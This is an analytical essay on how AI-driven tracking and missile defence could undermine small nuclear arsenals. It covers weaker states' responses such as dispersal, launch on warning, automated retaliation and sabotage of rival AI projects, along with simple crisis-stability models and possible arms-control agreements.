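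Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, expects advanced military technology to keep spreading to smaller powers, and rivals to soon copy or counter any advantage. Bracken also thinks AI, combined with sensors and hacked phones, can now track mobile targets that used to be safe. Bracken's example is an insurance company that uses a phone app to learn how a customer drives and whether a teenager has borrowed the car. This works because the customer agrees to install the app. A missile crew can leave its phones behind, although one careless soldier might reveal a convoy.

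Perry World House expects armed forces to adopt AI slowly. Slow adoption could protect a weaker state for several years, but it would also delay any benefit that state gained from downloading an open model.

An ally can provide the sensors and data as well as the software. After the May 2025 conflict, a senior Indian general, Rahul Singh, said China had given Pakistan live information about Indian positions. Pakistan denied it. If China did the same in a nuclear crisis, its satellites might give Pakistan warning that Pakistan's own sensors could not. But the ally can switch off a borrowed system, and it might hold back its best methods to keep them secret.

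A nuclear guarantee gives an attacker more weapons to fear but does not make the victim's own weapons safer. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of disarming a small state and thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the state's ally will retaliate. The attacker's chance of escaping retaliation falls from 90 to about 68 percent. Pimpale notes that NATO's collective defence could force an attacker to deal with several arsenals at once, but finds it extremely unclear whether Britain and France would fight China over an attack on the United States.

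The most exposed nuclear states lack the strongest security guarantees. Britain and France have an American guarantee, though Donald Trump's statements about NATO have made it less certain. North Korea has defence treaties with China and Russia, but neither ally explicitly promises to use nuclear weapons on its behalf. Pakistan has no defence treaty with China, and India has no nuclear ally.

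## How the weaker state responds, and what that does to a crisis

A nuclear state that falls behind in AI can build more weapons, spread them out, keep them ready to fire, let officers or machines fire them without a leader's order, or try to slow its rival's AI development. Most of these steps make a disarming strike harder, but several also make a mistaken war more likely.

### More weapons, spread more widely

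Building more weapons is the simplest response, but it is slow. North Korea has roughly 60 to 100 weapons and can make enough material for 7 to 18 more a year, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026). If it has 60, each with a 5 percent chance of surviving an attack, the basic survival formula gives the attacker a 4.6 percent chance of destroying them all. If AI then halved each weapon's chance of surviving, North Korea would need about 120 weapons to keep the attacker's chance the same. At Han's rates, the extra 60 would take between three and nine years, while the attacker might install better software in months. The new warheads would also need their own launchers and hiding places.

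China can afford a much larger build-up. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that China is on course to grow its arsenal from about 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. The danger is that the United States will respond. Perry World House lists American worry about China's growing arsenal among the main obstacles to extending New START. The build-up makes China's weapons harder to destroy, but it also helped to remove the treaty's limit on the American forces that might attack them.

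Dispersal can work within hours if the launchers already exist. It uses fuel, wears out vehicles and tires crews, and it puts warheads in the hands of junior officers on open roads. It also looks much like preparation for an attack. A rival considering a first strike would know that its best chance was about to disappear, and might attack sooner. Routine peacetime patrols avoid sending this signal in a crisis, but they cost more and give the rival more chances to study the launchers.

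Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, considers another form of dispersal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. A state with few submarines or bombers could put nuclear weapons on uncrewed ones that stay out for months. These would spend less time at base but have no crew to notice a mistake. Russia has gone furthest toward this with its Poseidon underwater drone. In 2016, the American general in charge of nuclear bombers wanted the new B-21 to have a crew, especially for nuclear missions.

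### Quicker and more automatic retaliation

A state that fears losing its weapons on the ground can keep them ready to launch on warning of an attack. This is cheap if the missiles and sensors already exist, and it could save silo missiles that hiding could not protect. But it also makes the state more likely to fire because of a false alarm. If higher alert raised the annual risk of a mistaken launch by half a percentage point, the added risk over 20 years would be nearly 10 percent.

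AI could push states to adopt launch on warning, or to give commanders advance permission to fire, even if no one was trying to find and destroy their missiles. Horowitz notes that leaders may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they have no time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Under a 2022 North Korean law, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan drawn up in advance, if an enemy attack endangers Kim Jong Un's command system. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this as a way to deter an attack on the leadership, which South Korea and the United States have rehearsed. "Automatically" need not mean that a computer would launch the missiles, since officers could act on standing orders.

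If Kim delegated launch authority, killing him would no longer prevent retaliation. But an officer who lost contact with the capital would have to judge whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. Analysts quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* warned that delegating launch authority in a crisis could make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely. Kim may also be reluctant to share this power. Cole reports in *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026) that the constitution North Korea published in November 2026 strengthened Kim's authority over the nuclear forces.

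Goldstein and Salib describe more extreme arrangements, such as a system that launches a state's weapons unless it regularly receives a coded signal to hold fire. An attacker that cut communications would then trigger retaliation instead of preventing it, but an ordinary fault that blocked the signal would also cause a launch. If the signal had to arrive twice a day and failed to arrive once in 100,000 times, the chance of an accidental launch would be about 0.7 percent a year.

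A weaker state could even threaten to detonate a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory, hoping the smoke and dust would wreck the world's climate. Missile defences could not stop that, but the stockpile would have to survive a first strike, and the state would be threatening its own people along with everyone else.

### Does automation make a threat more believable?

Schwartz and Horowitz worry that states might automate their weapons to win disputes as well as to survive an attack. If a nuclear threat would be suicidal to carry out, an opponent may expect a leader to back down at the last moment, which a machine would not do.

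In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in three survey experiments. Respondents in Britain read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

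In a survey of 800 members of the public, those who read about the automated threat thought nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely, and an accidental launch 13 points more likely, than those who read the other version. About 20 percent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 percent of the other group. A second survey of about 1,060 people used milder wording. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on support for defying the threat was no longer statistically significant.

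The 117 members of Parliament in the third experiment reacted differently. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, but their support for defying Putin was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought it easier to explain backing down from a machine.

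These results are weak evidence that a frightened state would gain much from automation. Respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real government might struggle to prove. The experiments also concern a threat made to protect a conquest. When a state faces a disarming strike, its rival already believes it would want to retaliate and doubts only whether it could. Automation helps if the attacker plans to kill the state's leaders or cut their communications, but it does nothing for launchers that the attacker has found and destroyed.

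Horowitz expects a state's temptation to automate to depend on how safe it thinks its weapons are. States that feel secure can keep slow, human procedures, while highly vulnerable ones such as North Korea, or even Pakistan, may be more willing to risk automation. Vulnerable states also have reasons to hold back, since leaders usually want to keep control over escalation and armed forces don't like weapons they can't fully test.

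### Sabotaging the rival's AI

The weaker state could also try to stop the gap from growing. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's attempt to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others before it succeeds. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter states from making the attempt.

The weaker state can escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation AI superpowers are in, because attacking a big AI project is much easier than protecting one. Data centres above ground can't withstand modern missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred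 billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

They don't expect this balance to maintain itself. They want states to explain in advance which actions would bring which response, to build large data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also want states to agree not to fortify data centres. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

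MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A nuclear state promises to retaliate after an attack, which everyone would notice. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival finishes a project, so it must judge from outside how close the rival is. It could misjudge and act after the rival already has what it wanted, or act too early and attack a country over a commercial data centre.

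Karl Mueller, a defence analyst, examines attacks on AI projects in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and several of the points raised there count against MAIM:

- America's AI industry is so large and spread out that crippling it would take far more than a few small strikes, and a large attack could start a major war;
- small, covert attacks are hard to trace, so the threat of punishment may not deter them, but they may also achieve little;
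- a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy a better one, so a threat to respond in kind might not restrain it;
- a government that wanted to reassure its rivals by leaving its AI projects exposed would need the cooperation of the private companies that own them.

The difficulty of tracing sabotage affects both sides. If a state's AI training run fails because of a software fault, the state may suspect sabotage and retaliate against a rival that did nothing.

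Sabotage also leaves much of the danger in place for a state worried about a disarming strike. Wrecking a rival's next model would not remove its radar satellites or the image-recognition software it already uses. Existing models can run in many places, and their owners can keep copies. MAIM is not much use to the most exposed states either. China might be able to threaten American data centres, but North Korea would invite the war it fears if it attacked them.

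### When striking first pays

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. A small model shows when a weaker state might think it would gain. Let F be what the state expects to lose if it strikes first, and S what it expects to lose if its rival does. If the state waits, and the chance of an attack is q, its expected loss is qS. Striking first pays only if F is less than qS, or

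q > F/S

A weaker state can't disarm its rival, so it would suffer terrible retaliation if it struck first. Suppose its loss from striking first (F) is 95 and its loss from being struck first (S) is 100. It should then attack only if it is more than 95 percent sure that its rival is about to. Its weapons may be very vulnerable, but firing them first would hardly reduce the destruction it suffers.

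Less drastic responses have much lower thresholds. The table assumes that all-out war costs 100, and the other numbers are also illustrative.

| Response | Assumed effect | Better than waiting if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Raise alert | Halves the chance of attack, but adds a 1% risk of accidental war | 2% |
| Threaten limited nuclear use | Cuts the chance of attack by three-quarters, but adds a 5% risk of war | 7% |
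| Use a few nuclear weapons | Ends the crisis at a cost of 10 half the time, and leads to all-out war otherwise | 55% |
| Attack with everything | Costs 95 | 95% |

A frightened state is therefore far more likely to raise its alert level or make threats than to attack. With these numbers, raising the alert level is the best choice when the chance of being attacked is between 2 and 16 percent, and making threats is better above that. The violent options become attractive only if the milder ones fail. In this model, a leader who has tried both milder options and still thinks an attack is 60 percent likely would do better to use a few weapons than to wait.

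The 95 percent threshold for an all-out attack could fall if the stronger state's plan depended on a few satellites or command posts, because the weaker state might blunt the coming attack by hitting them first. That could reduce F to 60 and the threshold to 60 percent. Leaders might also count losing their whole arsenal unfired as an additional loss of 20, which by itself would raise S to 120 and lower the threshold from 95 to 79 percent. False warnings don't change the threshold, but they can push a leader's estimate of q above it within minutes.

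The AI gap affects the stronger state's threshold for striking first more than the weaker state's. Suppose better tracking and missile defence would let the stronger state strike first and lose only 20 units, while it would still lose 100 if it were struck. It then expects to lose less by striking first if it puts the chance of being attacked above 20 percent. The weaker state can work this out too, so it raises its alert level. The stronger state sees missiles being readied and raises its estimate of the chance of an attack from 10 to 25 percent. Striking first now seems the less damaging choice, although neither side wanted a war. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In practice, moral objections and doubt about whether the strike would work would raise the stronger state's threshold, perhaps by a great deal.

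Putting forces on alert can also backfire. The model's results in the table are based on the assumption that alert halves the chance of attack. If alert frightened the rival enough to increase that chance, it would never be worthwhile in the model, but a leader would have no reliable way of telling whether it would raise or lower the chance overall.

### Fear of a capability that may not exist

The model depends on what leaders believe. Mueller argues that beliefs and expectations about advanced AI matter more for stability than how fast the technology actually advances. Even if AI could never make a disarming strike reliable, a government might attack because it thought its rival was about to gain that ability. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that such a government may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

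Software makes these fears hard to dispel. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is building a system to track its launchers. If the system required new satellites, spies and telescopes might detect them 90 percent of the time, so finding nothing would cut the estimate to about 4 percent. If it required only better software, which they might detect 10 percent of the time, finding nothing would leave the estimate at about 28 percent. The rival can't easily prove its innocence either, because it would have to reveal how its software works to show that it can't find the launchers.

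Horowitz describes three stages in how people judge a new technology. They expect too much of it at first, may trust it too little after some failures, and learn to judge it accurately with experience. The first stage is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews who trusted their system's identification of targets shot down friendly aircraft. A government with the same faith in its tracking software might take risks in a crisis that the software didn't justify.

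The two sides can also judge the leader's AI differently. If the leader's generals distrust their new system while the weaker state's generals believe the publicity about it, no attack is coming, but the weaker state puts its missiles on alert anyway. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what its AI can do. This will be difficult for the United States, because the loudest claims come from companies seeking investment, and the government has little control over what they say.

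A state may also attack because it expects to be worse off later. Unlike an attack in the crisis model, this doesn't require the state to believe its rival is about to strike. Suppose a state rates the harm it would suffer from carrying out sabotage, including the risk of retaliation, at 10, and the harm of living permanently at a rival's mercy at 50. Sabotage would then look worthwhile if the state saw more than a 20 percent chance of ending up at the rival's mercy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the main dangers of a race to build AI that matches people at every mental task. They think such a war is especially plausible if the leader in the race can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others.

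There are good reasons to doubt that the weaker state would start a preventive war. Mueller points out that wars between states are rare and that leaders don't usually take large risks knowingly. Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States develop advanced AI first, then copy it and put it to better use. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, expect any lead to be short and its size uncertain, which makes a drastic response harder to justify. But Mueller also notes that Japan's leaders started a disastrous war with the United States in 1941 when they saw their position worsening. Small acts of sabotage are more likely than a large attack, and the main danger is that one of them escalates into a larger conflict.

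Analysts disagree about whether faster progress would make this period safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty about what each state can do, so a quick and open race might be more stable. Brundage thinks haste leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but a government that had found a way to track its rival's missiles would have strong reasons to hide it.

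### How AI could make deterrence steadier

AI may also reduce some of these dangers. If it recognised a missile launch or identified a false alarm sooner, leaders would have longer to think. An American president may have only two or three minutes to weigh the options, so two extra minutes would nearly double that time. Horowitz adds that tired, angry or badly trained people make mistakes that good software might prevent. During the stage when people trust AI too little, they could miss a false alarm that the software would have caught.

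Kreps goes further and suggests that advanced AI could help governments predict each other's behaviour, and so misunderstand each other less. That seems optimistic for a crisis in which both sides are using AI to deceive.

The stabilizing uses of AI are easiest for states that already feel safe. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can use AI to check a warning and then wait for confirmation, while one that expects to lose its missiles within ten minutes may use the same AI to launch sooner. AI could therefore reduce tension between two secure rivals but increase it when one of them feels vulnerable.

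### What the two sides might agree

Arms control is in poor shape, and New START has no replacement. In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met around a summit in Shenzhen. Before they met, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cited a report that the three countries were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Afterwards, Lenta.ru reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds to speak of renewed arms control talks. But the three governments plan to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

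A promise to keep humans in control of launches is the easiest agreement to reach. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls this principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed what it means or how to enforce it. Kimball proposes a binding commitment, technical talks on "firebreaks" that would stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation, and an end to plans for prompt retaliation. A state that feared a disarming strike would find it hard to give up those plans unless something else made its weapons safer from attack.

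Limits on missile defence would help more directly. Interceptors in orbit are hard to hide, so a rival could count them. By the American Physical Society's estimates, a limit of 1,600 interceptors would allow a defence against four liquid-fuel missiles launched together, or one solid-fuel missile. That would offer some protection against North Korea without undermining China's ability to retaliate with dozens of missiles. Limits on radar satellites would be harder to design, because the satellites that could track missile launchers also monitor ships, floods and conventional armies.

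Limits on the AI itself look least practical. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look almost identical, and inspectors who examined it closely enough to tell them apart would learn valuable secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies could agree to mark military AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI systems could act as inspectors, examining a project and reporting only whether it broke the rules, but nobody has yet built such a system that both sides would trust.

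States could also promise to leave each other's nuclear command systems alone. Nobody could verify compliance, and a spy might break the promise. Even so, it would make it easier to treat any intrusion as a serious warning and give each government a reason to keep its own hackers away.

Advance notice is a more modest measure but easier to check. States could announce missile tests, large exercises that send launchers into the field, and major changes to warning systems. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement that helped American and Soviet ships avoid dangerous encounters. These measures could keep an exercise or an accident from looking like the start of a war, though they wouldn't stop satellites from finding launchers.

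Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons than about traditional treaties. It expects armed forces to adopt AI slowly, so it thinks an agreement need not be out of date as soon as governments sign it. Much will depend on China, which has resisted a three-way treaty on warhead numbers partly because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) explains. Limits on interceptors might appeal to China more than limits on warheads.

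### Why the leader in AI might accept limits

A state with a large lead might gain by giving up its advantage, even if its rival has no equivalent to give up. If the advantage pushes the rival to put its forces on higher alert, the rival could launch by mistake and destroy the leading state's cities. On the earlier figures, keeping the advantage would make sense only if its benefits outweighed a nearly one-in-ten chance of nuclear war over 20 years. Those benefits would be very small if the leading state would never trust its AI enough to order a first strike.

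The leader may also fall behind later. China has the industrial capacity to build a missile shield in orbit, and a limit on orbiting interceptors would keep such a shield from threatening American missiles. The leader would give up almost nothing by accepting some limits, because they cover weapons that it could not afford or that might not work. It could also ask for something in return, such as a cap on Chinese silos or Russian underwater drones.

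Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes sense at most if the other side is certain to race, and that each side can influence whether that happens. They model the view of racing's supporters as a game in which each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing, so each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs for leaving out the catastrophes a race could cause, including nuclear instability.

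That argument is weaker for a government that believes its lead is about to become decisive. It would see an agreement as giving away a victory, and its domestic opponents would accuse it of doing so. American leaders also want missile defences against North Korea, whatever China does. Agreements are therefore easiest to reach while neither side knows who will be ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty when neither could build a defence that worked against the other. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, when Russia was much weaker and American leaders wanted defences against smaller states.
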